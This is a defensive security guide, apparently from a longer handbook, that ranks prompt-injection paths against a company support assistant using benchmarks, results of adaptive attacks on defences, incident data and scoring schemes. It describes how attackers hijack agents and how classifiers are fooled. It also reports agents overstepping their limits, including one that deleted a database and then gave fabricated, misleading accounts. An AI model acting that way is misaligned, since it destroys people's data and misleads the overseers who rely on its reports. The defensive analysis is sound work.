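AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, established much of the current method. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes its design. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack, and combines ordinary user tasks with injected ones in more than 900 ways. The injected text sits where an outsider's text would appear, such as the body of an email. A program then checks whether the money moved or the email went out, so nobody has to judge from the agent's answer whether it obeyed the injected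 instructions.

The benchmark's original attacks are fixed texts, and results against them are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers still use its environments, but with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model or its defences. Hofer and colleagues tested two automated methods on 80 pairs of tasks. One used the model's internal calculations to choose individual tokens, and the other had a second language model rewrite the injection after each failure. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the token method succeeded 24.1% of the time and the rewriting method 45.2%.

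Against GPT-5, the rewriting method had a success rate of about 5%, but it succeeded within four attempts in 30% of cases. Four attempts at 5% each can't produce a success in more than 20% of cases, so the paper presumably counts attempts differently for each figure, which a reviewer who copied only the 5% would miss.

In the same paper, injections optimised on the small open models didn't work on GPT-5, so someone attacking the example assistant needs access to the model the company uses, or to one like it. That gives some protection, but anyone can buy access to most commercial models. Injections written to work across many tasks did at least as well as those written for one task, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the support worker will ask the assistant to do with the ticket.

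The number of attempts can change a result more than the choice of model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which "very strong" attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The gap suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts mostly succeed in the easy ones. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the risk, but using the single-attempt rate for an attacker who can retry would understate it far more.

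The likelihood also depends on the agent's tools and surroundings. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's published report on the model's tests), reports that all 200 injection attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The example assistant does neither job, and a reviewer can't tell from these two figures which job is closer to what it does.

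The likelihood also depends on what the attacker asks for. A typical injected task in AgentDojo is to send calendar entries to an outside server, which has little to do with the user's request. The request in the direct path's ticket is routine, as was the one in Khan's test title at Cline. A model that scores excellently on out-of-place requests could still be easily misled about which version is the fix.

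### Recent results

Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models with automated attackers. For browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and measured the share of individual attacks that succeeded. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the results OpenAI published in August 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's tests of a model released in July.

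| Model | Test | Attempts counted | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's very strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser agent, adaptive attacker | Each attempt | 8.0%; 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6%; 57.1% after 200 with safeguards | VentureBeat |
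| GPT-5 | AgentDojo, rewritten attacks | Each attempt, and within 4 | About 5%, and 30% | Hofer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Each attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Almost every row uses a different test, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Comparisons within a test are more reliable. On Gray Swan's general test, Opus 5 resisted injections considerably better than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists injection resistance as the largest gain in its agent safety tests.

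No attack succeeded against browser agents in the 129 scenarios. This is impressive, but it doesn't rule out success the way removing a tool rules out attacks that need it. If the scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, slightly above the 2% in the worked example.

The 2.0% result also gives a rough idea of how much a current model might help. If attempts were independent, 2.0% after 15 attempts would become about 13% after 100, and the all-or-nothing pipeline would halve that to about 6%. The estimate is for Gray Swan's scenarios, and attacks through the assistant's tickets may be easier or harder.

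A reviewer can easily choose the wrong failure rate from OpenAI's results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but a prompt injected through a ticket is an indirect attack, and the failure rate for those was about 75 times higher. Two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. TechRepublic notes that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in production, which also depends on how many attempts an attacker makes and on every later step of the path.

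### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A developer can try to lower the hijack probability by training the model to ignore injected instructions, or by adding a classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or malicious. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested such defences by attacking 12 published ones. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

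Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the attacker's aim, and uses the scores to write better ones. The group also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. The results for the defences against prompt injection included these:

| Approach | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
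|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or malicious | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Also classifies text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

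With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against the prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The models and tasks were of the same kind, so the difference came from the attacker. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers did not look suspicious. One read like a company policy about record-keeping, and a classifier strict enough to catch it would also have flagged a lot of ordinary mail.

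Human attackers beat every defence they tried. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The human result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show how likely a single attacker with a trial account is to succeed.

The tests also favoured the attacker in ways a real target might not. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and their search received each classifier's confidence score after every attempt. The example assistant would give much less feedback, perhaps only the wording of a reply. The researchers wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it takes, and they warn that their figures for different defences aren't comparable. A 96% success rate at the end of a search also doesn't mean 96% of tickets would work.

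A path estimate should assume that instruction training and classifiers make the hijack less likely by an amount that depends on the attacker. Suppose the company adds a classifier that catches nine in ten known injections. Against someone who copies texts from the internet, the 2% might well fall to 0.2%, and the path estimate from 43% to 9%. Against someone who keeps only the texts that pass the classifier, the path estimate could stay close to 43%. The reviewer should record two estimates, one for each kind of attacker. Nasr and colleagues also regard classifiers as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

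Multiplying the miss rates of several classifiers wrongly assumes that their misses are independent. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks don't necessarily miss only 1% together, because a text that reads like ordinary office mail is likely to get past both. The paper reports that its attacks still worked against several classifiers combined.

### Defences since then

Developers have since made progress, and more of them now test against attackers who adapt. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the older safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones brought it down to 1.4%. Each figure covers at least about 2,200 attempts, so the drop to 1.4% is unlikely to be due to chance. But Anthropic designed both the safeguards and the attacker, and an outsider might find approaches that Anthropic didn't anticipate.

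In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026), of Microsoft, compared a model's internal state when it followed an embedded instruction with its state when it resisted one. The average difference gives a direction associated with treating text as an instruction. CounterSteer subtracts this direction from the model's internal state as it reads each token of a tool's result. The method doesn't classify text as malicious or harmless, so the attacker has no classifier to fool.

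On the two models that Russinovich examined most closely, the defence cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 67% to 17.5% and from 73% to 18.8%. None of 2,052 attacks replayed from an earlier human competition worked. Across five models, the agents kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, by one measure. These are good results for a defence that needs no retraining, although they come from its inventor's own tests. The adaptive attacker still succeeds about a quarter as often as before, and a patient attacker can make up for the lower rate with more attempts.

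CounterSteer is also weaker against the kind of attack the example assistant faces. Russinovich distinguishes hijacking a tool, where the attacker causes a call the user never wanted, from manipulating a parameter, where the call is legitimate but the attacker chooses one of its arguments. If a support worker asks the assistant to deploy the fix and the ticket determines which version it deploys, the attacker has manipulated a parameter. CounterSteer resisted parameter manipulation in only 13 of 18 cases. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model would have to wait for the provider to add it.

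### OWASP's votes and incidents

Laboratory tests measure what happens when someone attacks, while records of real incidents might show how often injections cause harm. OWASP used such records for the first time in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and its classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 to sort them by risk.

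OWASP then combined the incidents with a vote by practitioners, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight. The project's leaders reasoned that one unusual year of data shouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of experts. A large disagreement between the two can still move a risk up or down the list.

The practitioner vote and the incident record disagreed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Excessive agency had more support from both. OWASP's announcement (2026) quotes Michael Bargury as saying that expert judgment and the record agree most clearly on this risk. His company, Zenity, backs the project and sells security for agents.

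OWASP says the count of injections is low because teams work hard to prevent them, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti reports that the list calls this a "defense effect". The explanation is plausible because even the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, and most would-be attackers probably don't run an optimisation program.

A sceptic can fairly reply that this reasoning would protect any risk's ranking from contrary evidence, because many incidents would be taken as a sign that the risk is serious, and few as a sign that people are working to prevent it. There may also be few incidents because few people attempted injections, or because those who did gained little. Steve Wilson of OWASP told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them, which makes it harder to credit defences with keeping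 the count so low.

How people record incidents could also lower the count. If an injected prompt gets an agent to leak customer data, the record may describe only the leak, and a classifier could reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure. The victim may never learn that a prompt was involved. At Cline, outsiders had to work out the likely role of an issue title from deleted activity.

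The incident data can't be used to choose between these readings because they include no count of attempts or of exposed agents. A reviewer shouldn't conclude from the ranking that prompt injection is likely, or from the low incident count that it is unlikely. First place mostly reflects the vote, and the incident count covers all kinds of applications, including many whose agents can't do much. The rank of excessive agency is better supported, but it isn't a measure of attacks either, because OWASP's definition includes accidents like the deletion of PocketOS's database.

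### Injection attempts in the field

A few organisations have looked directly for prompt injection attempts. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google first searched for well-known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each text seemed out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Most of the phrase matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so counting them all would have overstated the number of attempts.

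Many of the genuine injections were harmless. Some site owners hid instructions that changed an assistant's tone as a joke, and others wanted assistants to summarise their pages accurately, recommend their business or leave the site. Google found a small number that tried to steal data and several that tried to delete the files on a visitor's machine. These attempts looked like experiments or pranks by individuals, and Google saw little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

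The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The study doesn't give the number of malicious pages, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many. The search also excluded most social media and anything behind a login. Because it began with familiar phrases, it probably missed text that resembles an ordinary request, the kind OpenAI considers most effective. Public web pages are also a poor guide to support tickets, because someone who writes a page has to wait for an agent to visit, while someone who files a ticket knows the company will read it.

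Security vendors report more activity, but they sell protection against it and their data are hard to check. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes live injections that the vendor Forcepoint found on public websites and reported the same week Google published its study. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) states that detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the vendor observed.

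Check Point Research treats this as a sign that indirect injection is increasing, because longer texts are more typical of attacks hidden in content. The inference is reasonable, but length is only a proxy. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a marketing page, omits that qualification and says indirect prompt injections themselves rose fivefold. Changes in the company's customers or detection methods could also have contributed to the increase. A detection also doesn't show that any agent followed the injected instructions.

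These searches bear on how often people try, which the calculation so far has left out. The 43% is the probability of success if someone files 100 malicious tickets. If the reviewer thinks there's a one-in-five chance that anyone will do so this year, the probability for the year is 0.2 × 0.43, or about 9%. The one in five is mostly a judgment about who would gain from attacking the deployment, and the reviewer can't get it from the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub or from Google's web pages. The company's own past tickets are a better source. Recording the two numbers separately also helps, because a new model affects only the chance of success, while a public dispute with a customer could change the chance of an attack overnight.

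## Estimating what the path can damage and ranking it

How urgently the company should fix the deployment path depends on both the 43% estimate and the damage the path can do. That damage follows from the permissions of the agent identity at the end of the path. A tool's name or a credential's intended purpose can be a very poor guide to those permissions.

### Permissions instead of names

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 used a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove custom domains, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the side of Railway, the infrastructure provider. Railway offers tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or a single project. This one covered the whole account, so it could also delete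 storage volumes. Crane, PocketOS's founder, complained that Railway gave him no warning of this, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

A reviewer who considered only the token's purpose would have expected a website to go offline at worst. Listing every operation that Railway's interface accepted from the token would have shown that the deletion was possible.

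The example assistant has a similar problem. "Look up or edit a customer record" sounds like an operation on one record, but its service account can read and write all of them. For each path, the reviewer should answer five questions about the identity's effective permissions, including the indirect reach in the inventory. Here are the answers for the deployment path and for the disclosure path, in which a ticket gets the assistant to look up other customers and put their details in its reply:

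| Question | Deployment path | Disclosure path |
|---|---|---|
| What can the identity read, change or destroy? | It can install any version in the repository on the live servers | It can read any customer's record, which the assistant can then email to the attacker |
| How many people does this affect? | Every customer at once | One customer per lookup, and possibly all of them |
| How fast can it happen? | In one run of the pipeline | As fast as the assistant can look up records and answer tickets |
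| Can anyone undo it? | The team can reinstall the right version, but can't recover data stolen in the meantime | No |
| What further access does it give? | An old security hole may let the attacker into the servers | The details may help the attacker impersonate customers |

People are often too optimistic about whether damage can be undone. At Railway, whether a volume deletion was reversible depended on how it was requested. Customers had 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through the dashboard, but a deletion made through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

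A reviewer should count backups as a way to undo the damage only if someone has recently restored from them and the agent identity can't also delete them. The deletion at PocketOS made the backups look unavailable too, but Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full. In July 2026, a developer's agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*).

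### Blast radius and the likely effect

The blast radius is everything a hijacked agent could read, change or destroy with its access. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode, defines it as the union of all the agent's permissions. The reviewer should add the indirect reach from the inventory.

This gives the worst effect the permissions allow, which may be far worse than the likely one. At Cline, the stolen token allowed its holder to publish any code, but the person who used it only added the installation of OpenClaw. Rizwan calls the actual impact on users low but still treats the credential theft as serious.

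The worst permitted effect and the likely effect both belong in the path record. Ranking paths only by the worst permitted effect makes nearly every path that ends in an account with write access look catastrophic, so the ranking won't help decide what to fix first. Using only the likely effect means assuming the attacker won't do all the damage the access permits. The likely effect is more useful for comparing paths, and the worst permitted effect is more useful for deciding whether an agent should have the access at all.

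The number of people affected also has an upper limit and a likely value. Cycode writes that the Amazon Q attack sent destructive instructions to nearly a million developers, but that figure is based on the extension's total installations, which were more than 950,000. Some of those developers probably didn't update during the short time the compromised version was available, so the likely number is lower.

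### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a production database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Cycode reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent then fabricated data and gave misleading answers about whether recovery was possible. No attacker was involved in this incident or the one at PocketOS.

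When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the database, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the test environment, according to its reply quoted in Financial Express. This may not be the real cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may make it up. The reviewer can still estimate the damage without knowing the cause, because the token could delete the volume whether the agent had guessed wrongly or obeyed a stranger's ticket.

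The impact of a path doesn't depend on why the agent erred, so accidents at other companies are good evidence of the damage a permission can allow. However, an attacker who chose the target might do more damage with the same permission.

### How damage grows with time

Some damage happens at once, and some continues until somebody stops it:

Damage = immediate damage + rate of harm × time until someone stops it

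At Cline, almost all of it was the second kind. Likhith counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised release in about eight hours, an average of 500 an hour. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes around 90,000 downloads of the tool in a normal week, or about 536 an hour. The two rates are close, so the attacker apparently didn't need to do anything to spread the release, because people and automated builds downloaded it at the usual pace.

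The same entry reports that monitoring by the security firm StepSecurity detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after its publication. If Cline had withdrawn it then, it would have been downloaded about 120 times at the average rate, though the real number could have been higher or lower because downloads vary over the day. Withdrawing a release also doesn't repair the machines that already have it. Rizwan asks users to remove OpenClaw themselves, so each user's exposure could last much longer than eight hours.

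At PocketOS, the immediate damage was much larger. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. The outage then did more harm each hour to PocketOS and the car-rental businesses that use its software. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it lasted 30 hours. The data may have been missing for longer, because the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

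Agents can also repeat a small harm very quickly. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a developer who stopped the agent after one minute would already have lost about 28,000 files.

OWASP recommends rate limits and monitoring but warns that they limit damage rather than prevent it. A rate limit slows the harm, and monitoring can help someone stop it sooner. Neither helps much when a single permitted call destroys the whole database.

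### Ranking two of the assistant's paths

Suppose the company estimates that an old version on the live servers would cost $250,000 an hour and that the team would need eight hours to notice and replace it. The deployment path would then do $2 million of damage. If the disclosure path gave the attacker the details of 500 customers, at a cost of $100 each, it would do $50,000 of damage. The disclosure path is more likely to succeed, at 90%, because it doesn't go through the pipeline that might reject the request. These numbers are invented, as is the 43%.

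Multiplying the probability by the damage gives the expected loss, the average loss over many companies in the same position:

- Deployment path: 0.43 × $2,000,000 = $860,000.
- Disclosure path: 0.90 × $50,000 = $45,000.

The company should fix the deployment path first, even though the disclosure path is about twice as likely to succeed. The next table shows what happens to the order when one assumption changes:

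| Change | Deployment path | Disclosure path | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $860,000 | $45,000 | Deployment |
| A model that follows injections a tenth as often | $180,000 | $10,000 | Deployment |
| A test shows that the pipeline always accepts unapproved versions | $1,740,000 | $45,000 | Deployment |
| A test shows that it never does | $0 | $45,000 | Disclosure |
| The team replaces the old version within 20 minutes | $36,000 | $45,000 | Disclosure |
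| The attacker can get the details of all 40,000 customers | $860,000 | $3,600,000 | Disclosure |

A better model makes both paths less likely but doesn't change their order. Recovery time affects the ranking much more. At $250,000 an hour, the two paths rank equally if the team takes about 25 minutes to recover, so two companies with the same assistant may rank the paths differently if only one has practised returning to the right version.

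The number of customers in the disclosure path matters just as much. At $100 each, the ranking changes if the attacker can get the details of more than about 9,600 customers. The service account can read all 40,000 records, so the estimate of 500 needs a reason, such as a limit on how many records the assistant can look up for one ticket. If the reviewer can't find such a limit, he should use 40,000.

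Both probabilities also assume that someone files 100 malicious tickets. This doesn't affect the ranking if attackers are equally likely to try either path. They may try the disclosure path more often, because stolen customer details are easy to sell, while few people gain from putting an old version on someone else's servers. With the original figures, though, they would have to try the disclosure path about 19 times as often as the other before it ranked first.

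### Ranges and harm that nobody can undo

The expected loss of $860,000 is an average of two possible cases and doesn't match either one. If the pipeline accepts unapproved versions, the expected loss is about $1.7 million, and if it doesn't, the loss is zero.

Giving expected losses as ranges shows how uncertain the ranking is. The expected loss is between $0 and $1.7 million for the deployment path and between $45,000 and $3.6 million for the disclosure path. The ranges overlap, so the reviewer doesn't yet know which path should come first, although the single estimates of $860,000 and $45,000 would have put the deployment path clearly ahead. He can find out with fairly little effort by testing the pipeline and checking how many records the assistant will look up for one ticket.

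Irreversible harm needs a separate flag because expected loss doesn't distinguish it from harm the team can undo. The team can reinstall the right version, but it can't get customers' details back from the attacker. The $100 per customer also covers only the company's cost, which may be much less than what a customer loses when somebody uses their details for fraud. With a flag, a path that exposes customer details still gets attention when a low guess about its probability puts it near the bottom of the list.

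The flag works only if reviewers use it sparingly. Every disclosure, even of a version number, is irreversible in the sense that the attacker can't unread it. A reasonable rule is to flag a path if the harm is serious and the company can't repair it for the people affected.

### What CVSS can and can't score

Many companies rank security findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard method for rating a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. A scorer rates how difficult the attack is and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 4.0, the scorer rates the impact separately for the vulnerable system and for "subsequent" systems, which the attacker reaches through it.

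This separation suits agents. On the deployment path, the attacker's text enters through the assistant but the damage occurs on the live servers, so the scorer can rate the impact on subsequent systems as high. CVSS can also score an attack on an agent when a product has an identifiable flaw. EchoLeak, for example, has a score of 9.3, according to Cycode.

A chain of permitted actions is harder to score. Abdelwahab explains that at PocketOS, the request to delete the volume carried a valid token, and Railway's interface handled it like a request from any script. The database was lost, but it's debatable whether there was a vulnerability for CVSS to rate. The ticket form, deployment function and pipeline on the deployment path also work as designed. One scorer could treat the whole arrangement as vulnerable, but another might draw the boundary elsewhere and get a different result.

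The impact ratings are also coarse. Each is none, low or high, so "high" could mean ten affected customers or ten million. CVSS 4.0 has an optional metric for whether a system can recover, but it doesn't change the score.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP is developing an extension of CVSS for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

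Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The scorer gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memory, and whether it can modify itself. The threat multiplier ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one that attackers already use. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing controls to 0.67 for strong ones.

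In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which OWASP classes as high. In such cases, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. That is good advice for chains of permitted actions, which may have no flaw to patch.

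However, none of the ten factors measures how many people an attack affects, how fast the damage grows or whether anyone can undo it. As a result, an agent that shuts down a city's water supply scores 9.2 in OWASP's examples, while one that helps an attacker extort a single chief executive scores 9.3. Both scores are critical, and OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a severity band, so AIVSS doesn't really rank the extortion as worse, but its scores give users no reason to deal with the water supply first.

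All ten examples score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are critical. This is partly because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed no mitigation, but scores this close together would do little to help a company rank its own findings. Likelihood also has little effect on the highest scores. OWASP's example of tool misuse scores 9.9 when a working attack exists and would still score 9.7 if the attack were only theoretical.

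A related weakness is that the mitigation factor can lower a score by at most a third, because OWASP assumes that no control fully removes the risk an agent adds. That assumption is plausible for a classifier, but not when the company removes the function a path depends on. The path then no longer exists, so the reviewer should close the finding instead of reducing it from 9.9 to 6.6. OWASP calls the 0.67 minimum provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report results.

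OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores show only order, so averaging them is meaningless. Multiplying a score by a probability is meaningless for the same reason, but 43% of $2 million is an amount the company can compare with the cost of a fix. OWASP's team is working on a companion method that uses a decision tree to recommend an action. For now, a company that must enter a severity score for every finding can include the AIVSS band in the path record, but it should rank paths by the range of expected loss and the flag for irreversible harm.

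## Preventing the action by reducing tools, permissions and autonomy

The company doesn't have to break the six paths in the example assistant's attack tree one at a time, because they share several steps.

### Choosing where to cut

A cut set is a group of steps whose removal breaks every path to the goal. It is minimal if leaving out any one of its steps would reopen a path. The assistant's tree has seven minimal cut sets, and only some of them would survive an attacker who fully controls the model:

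| Steps to remove | Does the cut hold if the attacker controls the model? |
|---|---|
| The attacker identifies an old version | No, because he can guess version numbers or get the assistant to reveal them |
| All three routes by which the ticket's text reaches the context | Yes, but the assistant could no longer handle tickets |
| The assistant deploys by itself, and it recommends the version to a worker | No, because both depend on the model |
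| The assistant deploys by itself, and a worker tells it to go ahead | No, because the first depends on the model |
| The deployment function accepts an unapproved version | Yes |
| The pipeline starts without human approval | Only if the approver notices the problem |
| The service account installs the unapproved version | Yes |

The best candidates are the deployment function and the service account. A check at either point could refuse any version that no developer has approved, but the pipeline, which uses the service account, is the better place for it. A check in the assistant's deployment function would miss a request that reached the pipeline another way, such as with a stolen token. OWASP likewise recommends authorising every request in the system that receives it instead of relying on the model to decide.

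Six paths are few enough to check by hand, but larger systems can have too many. Jha, Sheyner and Wing proved in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that finding the fewest steps to remove so that every path loses at least one is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. A greedy method, which keeps removing the step that breaks the most remaining paths, usually gets close.

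For an agent, though, a greedy method would probably choose to block the hijack first, since nearly every path includes it. That doesn't help if nobody can make the hijack impossible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) draws the same distinction for a hypothetical attack that can spread through many agents by three routes. A reliable authorisation check outside the model would block all three, but a permission list that the model interprets would not qualify as such a check. The reviewer should therefore exclude every step that depends on the model's judgment before looking for the smallest set of steps to block.

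The smallest set of cuts may also be the most disruptive. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) weighs how much usefulness is lost by cutting a path when an attacker's text is stored, when the agent reads it, or when the agent attempts something risky. If the agent has to read outside content, the paper's policy allows it to do so and then reduces its capabilities, an approach that suits a support assistant.

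### Restrictions that leave another route open

A restriction can block one way of causing an outcome but leave the attacker another. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and determined which of them several coding agents could cause in each of their modes.

OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the agent's file-editing function but keeps the shell. The agent can still cause 537 of the 599 outcomes, the same ones as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the agent can cause only 76, compared with 552 in its other modes. These figures count the outcomes each configuration allows, which is what a reviewer who assumes a successful hijack needs to know. They don't measure how often an agent causes those outcomes.

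### Who can start the agent, and with which tools

At Cline, any GitHub user could start the triage agent by opening an issue. Letting only maintainers start it would stop strangers from trying injections as often as they liked, but each issue would have to wait for a maintainer. This control fails when the person who starts the agent can't see what it will read, as happened when the maintainer assigned Copilot an issue with hidden text. It does little for the example assistant, because support workers already have to start each task and will do so for any ticket that looks normal.

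Removing tools does more to prevent the action. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that current agents can by default call any tool at any time, even when an attacker may control the agent. The company could leave the deployment function out of every session that reads tickets, which is also one way to satisfy Meta's Rule of Two. A worker who wanted a deployment would then start a second session that reads no untrusted content.

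The extra session takes the worker a little time, and the worker may still copy into it the version number that the assistant recommended in the first session. Removing the function from ticket sessions therefore blocks the three paths in which the assistant deploys by itself, but not the three in which it persuades a worker.

### Narrow functions and checked arguments

For an agent that needs to write its output to a file, OWASP recommends a function that only writes files instead of a shell, because a shell would also let the agent run any other command. The equivalent change for the example assistant is to replace "deploy any version or branch" with "deploy a named, reviewed version".

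The drawback is that developers have to build a new function whenever the agent needs to do something new. Isolating an agent in a sandbox creates similar work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

Permission rules can also be broader than they look. For example, an agent allowed to run Python programs without asking can use them to do almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active command-line users had rules of this kind in June 2026. The company considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command.

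A narrow function still needs a check on its arguments, and the check has to run outside the model. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put such a check between an agent and its tools. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. The policy might allow a search for emails from one sender and nothing more.
2. An ordinary program compares every tool call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
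3. When the agent learns something new, the language model may propose a revised policy.
4. A solver, a program that compares the two policies logically, determines whether the revision allows any additional calls. If it doesn't, it takes effect automatically. If it does, someone has to approve it.

An injected instruction might fool the model that writes Progent's policy, but it can't add a permission without the user's approval. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. Progent approved every added permission automatically to simulate a careless user. When people reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of revisions needed approval.

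A simpler defence that selected the tools needed for each task, without checking their arguments, did worse on both security and usefulness. If a task requires sending one email, it must either allow all emails or block the one the user wanted.

Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures in another benchmark involved malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. The example assistant has a related problem, because a request to deploy an old version has the same form as a request to deploy the fix. A policy that took the version number from the ticket would approve the attacker's choice, so the check has to compare the version with a record that strangers can't influence.

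The company's list of approvals can serve as this record, but the pipeline must check more than whether a version was ever approved. Developers probably approved the old version two years ago, so it would pass that check. Each approval should therefore name the service, the exact version and the fault it fixes, and should expire after use. The drawback is that the assistant can't return to an older version in an emergency unless a developer approves it first.

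### Accounts, credentials and shared infrastructure

OWASP recommends carrying out each action with the rights of the user who requested it, instead of using a shared service account as the example assistant does. This takes some work, because every connected system has to recognise individual users, and scheduled jobs may have no user.

The requester's rights can also be too broad. If every support worker may read every customer's record, running the assistant under a worker's account hardly helps. EchoLeak worked within the employee's access. It would be better to limit the assistant to records that the worker may see and that belong to the customer whose ticket it is handling.

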